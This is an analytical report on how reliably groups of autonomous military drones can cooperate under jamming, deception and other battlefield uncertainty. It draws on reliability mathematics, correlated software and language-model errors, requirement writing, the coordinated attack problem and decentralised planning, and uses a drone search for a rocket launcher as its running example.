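# Reliable cooperation among autonomous military systems under battlefield uncertainty

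## What is being asked of the machines, and what the fog of war does to them

Autonomous military systems are aircraft, boats and vehicles that sense, decide and act towards a given goal without continuous human control. Armed forces are now buying them in groups. Several cheap drones working together could search, watch or attack over a wider area than one expensive aircraft, and could in principle carry on after an enemy has cut their radio links. It is hard to establish whether they can do so dependably, because people, and now machines, make military decisions with information that is often missing, late, false or contradictory. This condition is usually called the fog of war.

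Suppose four small drones must search a wooded area, four kilometres on each side, for a rocket launcher. When one drone finds it, two of them must hold it in view from different sides while the others finish the search. An operator several kilometres away sets the task and the boundaries. Ten minutes into the flight, an enemy jammer floods the radio band. The operator's screen freezes, and the drone in the north-east quarter stops transmitting. It may have crashed, or it may still be flying its search as planned. If the other three cover its quarter while it is still there, they waste battery and risk a collision, but if it has crashed and they stay away, a quarter of the wood goes unsearched.

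Soldiers already rehearse missions roughly like this. In June 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described a trial on Salisbury Plain, England, in which Australian, American and British soldiers programmed drones to fly to a location, divide the sector using swarming software and pick out targets in woodland.

### Groups, controllers and lost links

Uncertainty separates autonomy from ordinary automation. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) write in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* that where nothing unexpected can happen, "relatively straightforward automation will do". They also require persistence, so a machine whose first action destroys it has not shown autonomy. Both conditions are compatible with human supervision. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, insisted in 2012 that human operators supervise every autonomous system at some level.

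A group is two or more autonomous systems with a shared task, and a swarm is a group coordinated mainly by its own members. Cooperation means that members choose their actions based on one another's actions so that the shared task succeeds. Four drones that each follow a lane drawn up before take-off do not cooperate in this sense, because none of them would fly differently if another did. Lost link is the loss of communication with the operator or with other members. The distinction matters because a drone that has lost contact only with its operator can still coordinate with its neighbours.

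A single controller coordinates some groups of machines. On 8 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, American troops launched four first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot normally flies using video from an onboard camera, at a column of inflatable tanks. One drone led the other three, and one operator commanded all four, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026). The official who described the event did not specify whether AI was involved. A single controller keeps the group consistent because one computer holds one picture of the area and assigns all the tasks, so two drones do not receive the same task by mistake. However, the whole group depends on that computer and its communication links.

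In the alternative design, the drones decide among themselves. Each one applies the same rule, such as "go to the nearest patch that no drone has searched or claimed", to its own record of the search. Losing any one drone does not stop the group. But the rule divides the work sensibly only while the drones' records agree, and under jamming the records diverge.

Abbass and colleagues suggest that a member that can no longer communicate should fall back from interdependence to independence. They contrast this with co-dependence, in which harm to one agent directly harms the others. Independence keeps each drone useful, though it does not preserve cooperation. Suppose the four drones lose contact before they have divided up the wood, and each picks a quarter at random. The chance that they cover all four quarters is 4!/4⁴, about 9 per cent, and on average they search 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68 per cent,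 of the wood. Assigning the quarters before take-off solves this problem, provided that all four drones survive. If one crashes, its quarter goes unsearched and the other three cannot detect the gap.

### Uncertainty and friction

*On War* (1832), the unfinished book by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, is the classic account of how poor information is in war. It discusses uncertainty and friction, which people often confuse. Uncertainty is a commander's ignorance of where the enemy is, how strong he is and what he will do next. Friction is the accumulation of small difficulties that makes even simple acts hard. *Unpredictable Outcomes in Unstructured Environments*, by the Australian defence scientist Darryn Reid, quotes Clausewitz's line that the result is "inconceivable unless one has experienced war". Clausewitz observes that an army consists of individuals, any one of whom can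 hold up the rest.

Machines do not tire or panic, but a group of them has friction of its own. A cold battery shortens one drone's flight by a few minutes, another drone's clock runs slightly slow, and rain blurs the lens of a third. Each fault matters little alone, but together they can bring two drones to the launcher at different times, each with half a usable picture, when the task needed both there at once.

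Reid identifies interaction as another source of unpredictability in Clausewitz. The enemy reacts to what the drones do, and the drones react to the enemy and to each other. In Reid's view, controllers that interact in the same environment create the unpredictability they are meant to handle. This matters particularly for groups, since a fifth drone over the wood adds a camera but also gives the other four another moving object to adjust to.

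### Five kinds of fog

Clausewitz's terms are too broad for engineering, because a remedy for a silent radio does nothing about a decoy. It helps to classify battlefield uncertainty by what has gone wrong with the information.

- Missing information. A message or observation never arrives. Jamming is the obvious cause, but Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, written at the US Army Research Laboratory, point out that a force may also keep radio silence by choice, to avoid detection.
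- Late information. A report was true when a drone sent it and is false when another receives it. A launcher that moves at 40 kilometres an hour covers nearly 2.7 kilometres in four minutes, which is two thirds of the way across the wood.
- Sensor error. A camera mistakes a timber lorry for the launcher, or misses the launcher under leaves. Once a drone has passed the mistake on, the others may treat it as an observation of their own.
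- Enemy deception. The enemy sets out decoys, forges messages or imitates satellite navigation signals. Kott and Stump think the most dangerous form may be malware on a friendly machine, because the false report then comes from a genuine member of the group.
- Situations nobody foresaw. Refugees, say, have moved into the wood overnight and are sheltering under the launcher's camouflage nets. Any example one can write down is a slightly dishonest one, since a designer who reads it has now foreseen it.

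Different problems can look alike from inside the group. The silence in the north-east quarter might be due to a jammed radio, a slow relay, a faulty receiver on the listening drone or a trick, and each calls for a different response.

The five kinds also differ in how easily they can be measured. Sensor error is the easiest. Engineers can fly a camera over a thousand vehicles whose identity they know and count the mistakes. They can also measure how often messages go missing or arrive late at a given distance and jamming power, but repeated attempts to send a message may not fail independently. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and failures are independent, then three attempts all fail with probability 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If a single burst of jamming outlasts all three attempts, the failures are no longer independent, and the chance that all three fail rises towards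 30 per cent.

Deception is a worse problem because an opponent chooses it. A camera's error rate against last year's decoys may not predict its error rate against this year's, since an enemy who learns which decoys worked will build more of them. Analysts can still estimate how the group would perform if the enemy used a particular tactic, but they have much less basis for estimating how likely the enemy is to use it.

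Reid argues that probabilities fail altogether in situations nobody foresaw. A deterministic system, one that follows fixed rules, can still be unpredictable because a tiny difference at the start can grow until it determines the outcome. More data may not help, because long records converge on the true averages only under strict conditions, one of which is that the process generating the events never changes. Processes that meet these conditions are called ergodic. Other systems can look regular for a long time and then enter states that occur once and never return. An enemy who changes tactics every few weeks does not meet these conditions.

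Reid's last step draws on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that the future is more deeply uncertain than the roll of a die because nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. Assigning probabilities requires such a list, and the probabilities must add up to one. A designer who lists ninety-nine situations and divides all the probability among them has therefore given the hundredth a probability of zero without ever considering it.

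One reply is that designers could reserve some probability for "anything else" and estimate it from how often past exercises produced surprises. That seems worth doing, but it would estimate only how often surprises occur, not how they would affect the group, and the estimate would carry over only if the next war resembled the past exercises. Reid also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which the argument from unlisted outcomes does not need. This appeal is less persuasive because the theorems concern what formal systems of arithmetic can prove, and applying them to a battlefield is an analogy.

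Reid proposes dividing up resources instead of relying on forecasts. A commander, or a machine, first works out which outcomes are unacceptable and hedges against those. Any remaining resources can go toward risks where the potential gain is large and the force could absorb the loss. Good average performance does not help if the first failure is ruinous. In the search, an attack on the refugees is an outcome to hedge against, while sending a cheap drone low over an unclear shape is an acceptable risk. The drone's price matters because nobody will risk a machine that is too valuable to lose.

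### What the buyers ask for

The Pentagon also wants low-cost machines. On 16 March 2026 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) invited companies to propose prototypes for a programme called Swarm Forge. The United States lacks the stock and the doctrine to deploy cheap, coordinated robotic systems in mass, according to CDAO's *Swarm Forge Prototype Project* (2026). Companies had to show at least four small drones operating at once while communication was denied, degraded, intermittent or limited. The office wanted command, control and autonomy from several vendors, and would not count different aircraft from one vendor as a mixed swarm. It wanted the swarm to work in a "non-deterministic manner", which presumably means that the same starting point need not lead to the same actions. The missions include reconnaissance and "Find, Fix, Finish", military shorthand for locating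 a target, pinning down its position and attacking it. Validated packages of aircraft, software and tactics are to be ready to move to operational units within 90 days.

The list of desired attributes goes further, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’*:

- decentralised control, so that the loss of one system does not stop the rest, with AI agents that coordinate the machines and assign their roles;
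- navigation without GPS, by cameras or by inertial sensors that track the aircraft's own motion, and radio links that resist jamming;
- automatic target recognition, with "in-field learning" that can adjust confidence thresholds and types of classification during a mission;
- "minimal operator intervention", under "meaningful human command".

Most of what is being asked of the machines is a sensible response to missing information. A drone that navigates by camera does not need the satellite signal, and a group without a leader cannot be disabled by losing one. The effect on other kinds of uncertainty is more mixed. Learning in the field could help when circumstances change, but Kott and Stump warned that some of what a machine learns from on a battlefield may be deliberate deception. An enemy with enough decoys could in effect train the drones. Learning also complicates testing, since the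 software at the end of a mission may differ from the software that passed the trial. Kott and Stump also cautioned that when machines come from different vendors, none will be able to rely on built-in assumptions about how the others behave. A common message format would not remove that problem.

The two phrases about people are in tension, though they are compatible if command means setting the task, area and limits beforehand and intervention means steering during the flight. In 2019 Kott and Stump could still assume that human warfighters would control munitions. The office now seeks "end-to-end autonomous completion" of missions that end in an attack. How much a person decides at that final step depends on what "meaningful" turns out to require.

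Like the Pentagon, Britain is buying autonomous systems. After trials of two competing industry designs, its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) gave the British Army a test bed of eight uncrewed aircraft that operators command as a single group. The Army has completed eight weeks of experiments with it and plans more through 2027.

Swarm Forge drew 133 submissions, from which the Pentagon picked 25 companies for Crucible 2, an event planned for 22 to 26 June at Camp Blanding (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). The list included Anduril, Helsing, Palantir and Shield AI. It also included Auterion, whose software appears to have run the January drones. Some of the 25 were to demonstrate and others only to observe.

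Official results do not appear to be public. One participant, Lockheed Martin (2026), stated in September that it had shown its swarm software at the event and that the software delivered "both offensive and defensive capabilities". The company did not report the number of flights, the failure rate or whether there was any jamming. It did say that in a separate Army exercise, a defensive swarm formed an aerial barrier against incoming drones, and the barrier held after two of its members temporarily lost connectivity. This result does address missing information, but it comes from the seller, and briefly losing two links is a milder test than jamming that cuts off a whole group.

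Outsiders may now learn less about the office. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order that federal agencies use that term for AI. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes would continue. The redesigned website names only two officials, and spokespeople declined to describe other senior posts, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

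An officer could not decide from any of these announcements whether to send the four drones over the wood. The officer would need to know what reliability means for a group that can lose a member and still finish its search, what could make the group reliable when the information is bad, and what could demonstrate that reliability before anyone has to depend on it.

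## What "highly reliable" means for a group

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required, under stated conditions, for a stated time. Adams, in *Reliability*, a NASA tutorial, treats a reliability statement as complete only when it gives all four parts of the definition (probability, intended function, time and conditions). The Pentagon's acquisition guidebook uses a similar definition, according to *Reliability (glossary)*, an entry in SEBoK, an online handbook for systems engineers. "99 per cent reliable" is therefore incomplete until it is expanded into a claim someone could check, such as "In daylight, with wind below ten metres a second, this drone will send usable video for 30 minutes with probability 0.99". The time is easy to overlook, but if the drone is as likely to fail in one half-hour as in the next, its probability of lasting two hours is 0.99⁴, or about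 96 per cent.

A group's reliability depends on how consistently the group as a whole performs its function. The search of the wood can fail even when all four drones fly perfectly, if two of them cover the same quarter and leave another unsearched. The search can also succeed even if one drone crashes.

### Safety, predictability, robustness and resilience

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm. Sherwood (2018), in *Relationship of reliability and safety*, quotes *Engineering a Safer World*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." A drone that always refuses to act is safe but unreliable. A drone that hits the coordinates it receives 999 times in 1,000 is very reliable, but if someone sends it the coordinates of a hospital, it will very probably destroy the hospital.

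*Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, distinguishes reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how it will perform in a particular circumstance. A drone whose compass fails near every power line is unreliable in a country full of power lines, but its failures are predictable, so a planner can route it around them. A group searching a wood for a launcher might find it 99 times in 100, but by routes that nobody can foresee. That group is reliable, but its unpredictability is a problem for a helicopter pilot who has to cross the same wood.

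Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions depart from the stated ones. A camera that recognises launchers in clear daylight but fails in smoke is not robust, even if its reliability figure for clear daylight is accurate. Resilience is the ability to recover after losing a function. If a jammer breaks up the drones' radio network and the network re-forms within 30 seconds, the network is resilient. But if the task was to watch the launcher without a break, the group has still failed, because the launcher may have left during those 30 seconds.

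### Two failure rates behind one number

*Does "reliable" mean "safe" and or "secure" or neither*, a post to an engineers' mailing list on system safety, compares two programs. One works 99 times in 100 and kills 20 people the hundredth time. The other works 80 times in 100 and never harms anyone when it fails. A ranking based on reliability alone would put the first program ahead, even though its failures kill people.

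A group of military machines needs at least two reliability figures, one for how often it fails to do its task and one for how often it does something forbidden. Designers can often reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other. If a drone reports a launcher only when its software gives a very high confidence score, it will report fewer timber lorries as launchers but miss more real launchers.

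The two rates also depend on different things. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a launcher. On an empty test range, it will never make that mistake. Over a road with 200 civilian vehicles, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 per cent, assuming the mistakes are independent. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, argues that critics of such weapons treat reliability as a simple measure when it depends heavily on context and on the user. That seems right, and the same objection applies to a seller who quotes a single figure.

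Adding members to a group can lower its rate of missed targets but raise its rate of false alarms. Suppose each of ten drones has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a particular lorry for the launcher, and any one drone is enough to raise the alarm. The chance of a false alarm over the lorry is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If two drones must agree, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent. Both figures assume that the drones err independently, which is doubtful when they all look at the same lorry with the same software.

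### Ten drones, six needed

Many tasks need some minimum number of working members, and engineers call such a group a k-out-of-n system. It has n members and succeeds if at least k of them work. If each member works with probability r, and members fail independently, the reliability of the group is

R = Σ C(n, i) · rⁱ · (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. Each term is the probability that exactly i members work, and the sum is the probability that enough of them do.

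Suppose the officer sends ten drones over the wood, the search needs six, and each drone is 90 per cent reliable. The group fails only if five or more drones fail, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.16 per cent for that. The group therefore seems much more reliable than any one of its drones.

Now suppose that half of each drone's 10 per cent failure probability comes from one shared fault, such as a bad software update, that disables all ten at once. Each drone is still 90 per cent reliable, so tests of single drones would show no difference. But the whole group now fails in the 5 per cent of missions when the shared fault occurs, and independent failures add less than 0.01 percentage points. The group therefore fails about thirty times as often as before.

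A common-cause failure is a fault or event that disables or misleads several members at once. It can start outside the machines, as when a cold night weakens every battery or a jammer blocks every satellite receiver. The example deliberately uses a large shared portion, half of each drone's failure probability. If only a tenth were shared, the group would still fail 1.1 per cent of the time, nearly seven times as often as if the drones failed independently.

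Adding drones does not protect the group from the shared fault. If the group had twenty drones and needed six, independent failures alone would cause it to fail about once in a hundred billion missions, but with the shared fault it would still fail in 5 per cent of them.

The effect depends on how many spare members the group has:

| Drones needed out of ten | Group fails if failures are independent | Group fails if half of each drone's failure probability is shared |
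|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.16% | 5.0% |
| 7 | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| 8 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| 9 | 26% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |

In the last three rows, the shared fault helps. When the task needs all ten drones, any failure ruins a mission, so failures that occur together ruin fewer missions than failures spread across separate missions. Shared faults harm groups that rely on spare drones, and having spares is the usual argument for swarms.

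The formula also treats members as interchangeable. If only one of the ten carries the long-range radio, nine working drones may not be enough.

### Does a larger swarm fail less?

Researchers often call robot swarms robust because no single robot is essential. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in Numbers* (2006) that people made this claim more often than they supported it with analysis or experiment.

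Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested fault tolerance on ten small wheeled robots that had to move together towards an infra-red beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not the beacon's direction. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow did, and this difference moved the swarm towards the beacon as long as at least five robots took part.

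They began with the k-out-of-n formula, setting k at five and assuming that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails. Under those assumptions, the reliability of the ten-robot swarm drops quickly after about 100 minutes. They then induced failures and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to leave a failed robot behind. This would take 328 seconds if the failure did not slow the swarm at all. A completely dead robot was just an obstacle and raised the average only to 387 seconds. A robot whose motors had stopped but whose infra-red signals continued raised it to 879 seconds, because the others still detected it as a member and stayed close. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six runs out of ten.

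Bjerknes and Winfield then extended their analysis to larger swarms. A swarm's width grows with the square root of the number of robots and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time it takes to get clear of a failed robot grows in proportion to the number of robots, by about 88 seconds for each one. Other robots may fail during that time. Because the ten-robot swarm always got clear of one anchored robot but often did not get clear of two, they assumed that a swarm can tolerate the failure of 10 per cent of its members. On these numbers, a swarm of more than about 35 robots can expect to lose over 10 per cent of them during a single recovery. Their model puts reliability at about 0.9 for 20 robots and 0.5 for 40. If robots last 24 hours on average instead of eight, a swarm of 70 reaches 0.9.

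The results for more than ten robots are extrapolated, and the model assumes that every failure is of the worst kind. Drones over a wood do not crowd together on the way to a beacon, so the figure of 40 does not apply directly to them. But the mechanism also applies to other groups, where a half-failed member can do more harm than a dead one because the others continue to rely on it. For example, a drone with a dead camera that still claims patches of wood and reports them clear will leave gaps that no other drone tries to fill.

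Bjerknes and Winfield limit their conclusion to teamwork, where the result depends on the robots interacting. In parallel work, any one robot could do the whole job, and the others speed it up except when they get in one another's way. The search of the wood is mostly parallel work until a drone finds the launcher. Watching the launcher from two sides is teamwork, so one mission may need two values of k.

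Their remedy was to give robots ways to detect and respond to failed neighbours. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) presents a method that deals with gradual faults before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, it performed at least as well as waiting for faults to appear. Both approaches can make a large swarm more robust, but each adds a function that can itself fail.

### Independent authors, shared mistakes

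Drones' motors wear out at different times, but drones that run the same program share its bugs. One remedy, called N-version programming, is to have several teams write the program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. It is fully effective only if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students did not discuss the task with one another. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that the screening would not filter out common mistakes.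 Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million further cases and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 cases, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed together.

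Some of the shared mistakes were errors of geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is zero or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students at different universities shared such mistakes, so a common teacher or computer room is an unlikely explanation. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people go wrong in the same places.

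The result concerned one small application, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may fall short of what the independence theory predicts, not that the method never works. Defenders of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two accused some of them of misstating its findings.

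AI coding agents have now made it easy to produce extra versions. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification and 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. After screening, 48 programs remained, of which 27 never failed in a million cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs drew the wrong circle around three points, even when different agents wrote them in different languages.

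Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. This suggests that voting removed mistakes peculiar to one program and left those that programs shared. If three programs each failed independently on 419 cases in a million, two of them would fail together on about one case in two million, but the worst group did so on 419 cases in a million.

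### Correlated errors among AI models

These experiments concern programs with fixed instructions. A group of drones may also depend on trained AI models to interpret what the drones see or to assign roles, and a buyer might hope that models from different companies will catch one another's errors. Most of the large-scale evidence on whether they do comes from language models. It applies fairly directly to swarms coordinated by language models, but only by analogy to camera software.

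*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for which company made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both got wrong.

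Errors in the answer key may explain part of this similarity. When the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong, which makes accurate models look more alike in their errors. Even so, a buyer who picks the two most accurate models to check each other may be picking two that fail together.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of three models from different companies, including GPT-4o, had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other work, so the comparison is loose. Forecast errors can also correlate without any shared flaw in the forecasters, because a surprising event makes everybody wrong at once.

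Some pairs of models are much less likely than others to make the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares four pairs on a set of difficult questions. Among the cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 46.5 per cent for one pair to 2.1 per cent for another. Buyers can therefore find models that tend to fail differently, but they have to test the models together to identify them.

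The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme counts a swarm as mixed only if its aircraft come from several vendors. This rule tests whether the products can work together. It provides much weaker evidence that they will fail independently, because two vendors can buy the same satellite receiver or train their software on the same pictures of launchers.

### A requirement that someone could test

Before anyone can test a group, someone has to write down what it must do. But requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

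Section 4.2.1 of the guidebook illustrates the problem with a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. If engineers specify every detail, they may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other because the tool is an object. They can try listing the objects to avoid, but no list will include everything that might turn up. Or they may delete the detailed requirements as untestable and keep only a general aim, which leaves the designer without a clear idea of what to build.

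The underlying problem is that requirements are written before anyone knows in detail what the machine will encounter. A military plan for human crews can also leave a great deal unsaid because they fill the gaps with common sense, but a plan for machines has to spell it out. For operations with several autonomous systems, the guidebook adds that existing standards for describing shared tasks cover only simple ones.

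It recommends stating what the system should achieve while leaving the method open, using measurable goals, recording assumptions about the conditions, and checking the requirements for conflicts. For the ten drones over the wood, "highly reliable" could then become a five-part requirement. The figures here are illustrative.

- **Function.** Within 40 minutes, search at least 95 per cent of the wood. If the launcher is there, find it and hold it in view from two sides for ten minutes. The group must succeed in at least 95 missions out of 100.
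- **Operating conditions.** Daylight, wind below ten metres a second, no satellite navigation, radio outages of up to ten minutes, and enemy decoys of stated types.
- **Tolerated losses.** Any four drones, at any point in the mission. A drone that flies and transmits with a dead camera counts as a loss, and the group has to cope with it.
- **Forbidden outcomes.** No drone leaves the boundary, and no drone reports a civilian vehicle or shelter as the launcher, since artillery may fire on the report. The group may break these rules in at most one mission in 10,000.
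- **Fallback.** A drone that has heard no other member for five minutes stops searching and flies home at its own assigned height. If fewer than six drones remain, the group stops the search and reports which parts of the wood it has not covered.

The function and the forbidden outcomes have separate probabilities, so a good record on one cannot hide a bad record on the other. Showing that a group meets a limit of one in 10,000 would take a very large number of trials.

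Writing the parts side by side also exposes conflicts. If refugees are sheltering under the launcher's camouflage nets, the function requires a report but the forbidden outcomes rule it out. This is the same contradiction as in the robot arm example, and whoever writes the requirement has to decide which part takes priority. Giving priority to the forbidden outcomes seems natural, but the group will then fail its task whenever the enemy parks among civilians, and the enemy may learn to exploit this.

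The fallback is a sensible safeguard, but it is also a common cause of failure, because a seven-minute radio outage sends every drone home even though it lies within the operating conditions. If such outages occur in 8 per cent of missions, the group cannot succeed in more than 92 per cent of them, however good the drones are. The designer could let the drones search for longer without contact, but they would then be acting on older information. The buyer could instead cut the permitted outage from ten minutes to five. The group might then meet its 95 per cent requirement, but it would still fail just as often over the wood.

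## Acting together when messages may not arrive

The requirement for the ten drones is that two of them watch the launcher from two sides, even when there are radio outages. Suppose the launcher's crew will drive off as soon as they hear a drone. One drone arriving alone is then worse than none, because the crew will leave by the track that nobody is watching. The two drones therefore have to arrive together, and agree on when to do so over a radio link that sometimes drops messages.

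Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. It appeared in a 1975 paper as a story about gangsters, and in 1978 the computer scientist Jim Gray retold it with two generals. Their divisions camp on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both divisions attack at once, they win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

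### Why no number of messages is enough

General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and knows that A will not attack without it. A therefore has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and then does not know whether that message arrived.

Halpern and Moses (1990) turn this regress into a proof in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. They assume that the generals follow fixed rules and that neither attacks if no message arrives, then use induction on the number of messages that arrive before the attack.

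1. If no message arrives, B has never heard of the plan, so a joint attack is impossible.
2. Suppose that k messages are never enough, but that some set of rules guarantees a joint attack with k + 1. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the rules guarantee that both attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if the last message goes missing. The last message therefore made no difference, and k messages were enough after all, which is a contradiction.

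What the generals lack is common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Eφ means "everyone knows φ" and E²φ means "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", then common knowledge of φ is the whole series:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on.

Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows about the plan, and after the acknowledgement, A knows that B knows. Halpern and Moses prove that under any correct set of rules, the generals have common knowledge of the attack whenever they attack. They also prove that when delivery is never guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge that would not have become so without messages. So under any rules that never send one general in alone, neither general ever attacks.

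Guaranteed delivery does not solve the problem if the delay is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives, but takes either no time or one second. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver knows, the receiver must allow for that wait, and each further level of knowledge takes another second, so the fact never becomes common knowledge. If every message took exactly one second, the fact would be common knowledge one second after sending. Real radios and clocks always leave a little uncertainty about the delay.

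Taken literally, this means that no practical computer network can reach common knowledge of anything new, yet networks coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses explain that common knowledge corresponds to perfectly simultaneous action, which few tasks need. If a radio delivers each message to all members within a half-second window, they can act within half a second of one another. Over a link that may lose messages, no rules can guarantee even that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. But the theorem rules out only certainty, so the generals can still attack together with high probability if they know something about how often messengers get through.

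### What a 20 per cent loss rate costs

Suppose drone A chooses when to go in and sends the time to drone B. Each message has a 20 per cent chance of getting lost, independently of the others. B goes in if it receives the order. A can go in regardless, or it can wait for B's acknowledgement. The last column adds a jammer that blocks the link in both directions on 10 per cent of missions.

| Rule | Both go | Neither goes | One goes alone | One goes alone, with jammer |
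|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order, A goes regardless | 80% | 0% | 20% | 28% |
| One order, A waits for one acknowledgement | 64% | 20% | 16% | 14.4% |
| Three copies of the order, A goes regardless | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| Three copies of the order, A waits for any of three acknowledgements | 98.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

A single acknowledgement barely helps. The order arrives 80 per cent of the time and the acknowledgement is then lost 20 per cent of the time, so B goes in alone on 16 per cent of missions. Sending the order three times works much better, because the chance that all three copies fail is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. But this assumes that the failures are independent. If the jammer blocks every copy on 10 per cent of missions, the chance that A goes in alone is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7 per cent, and extra copies cannot bring it below 10 per cent.

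Acknowledgements are more useful against the jammer than against random loss. If the whole link is jammed, B receives no order and A receives no acknowledgement, so both stay away. Compared with sending three copies and no acknowledgement, this rule cuts the share of missions on which one drone goes in alone from 10.7 to 0.7 per cent. The share on which both go in falls only slightly, from 89.3 to 88.6 per cent. The rule fails if the enemy lets the order through and then starts jamming, because B will go in while A is still waiting for the acknowledgement.

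The best rule depends on how bad each mistake would be. A should wait for the acknowledgement if a lone drone would scare off the launcher, but go if a lone drone would only get a poorer view.

### Planning for members that see different things

The generals make one decision, but drones on a mission make hundreds, each with different information. The standard mathematical model for this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it for m agents with these parts:

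- a set S of possible states of the world, with a starting state s₀. For the search, a state would include the position of every drone and of the launcher;
- a set of actions for each agent, and probabilities P(s′ | s, a¹, …, aᵐ) that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a¹ to aᵐ;
- a reward R(s, a¹, …, aᵐ), which all the agents share;
- a set Ωⁱ of possible observations for each agent i, and probabilities O(o¹, …, oᵐ | a¹, …, aᵐ, s′) of what each agent observes in the new state;
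- a number of time steps, T.

Agent i follows a local policy δⁱ, a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations i might have made. Each drone's action can therefore depend only on what that drone has observed. Sending a radio message counts as an action, and hearing one counts as an observation. The planner looks for the set of policies (δ¹, …, δᵐ) with the highest expected total reward.

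This restriction makes planning much harder. If a single agent can see the whole state, an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If that agent has only a partial view, exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues prove that with two or more agents the problem is NEXP-complete, which means it is among the hardest in the class nondeterministic exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and the worst-case time is probably doubly exponential, so the exponent itself grows exponentially.

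Their proof uses a puzzle about covering an enormous grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. Two agents each see one position on the grid and must name a tile for it without knowing which position the other saw. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agreed on a complete and valid tiling beforehand. Planning for the two agents is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle.

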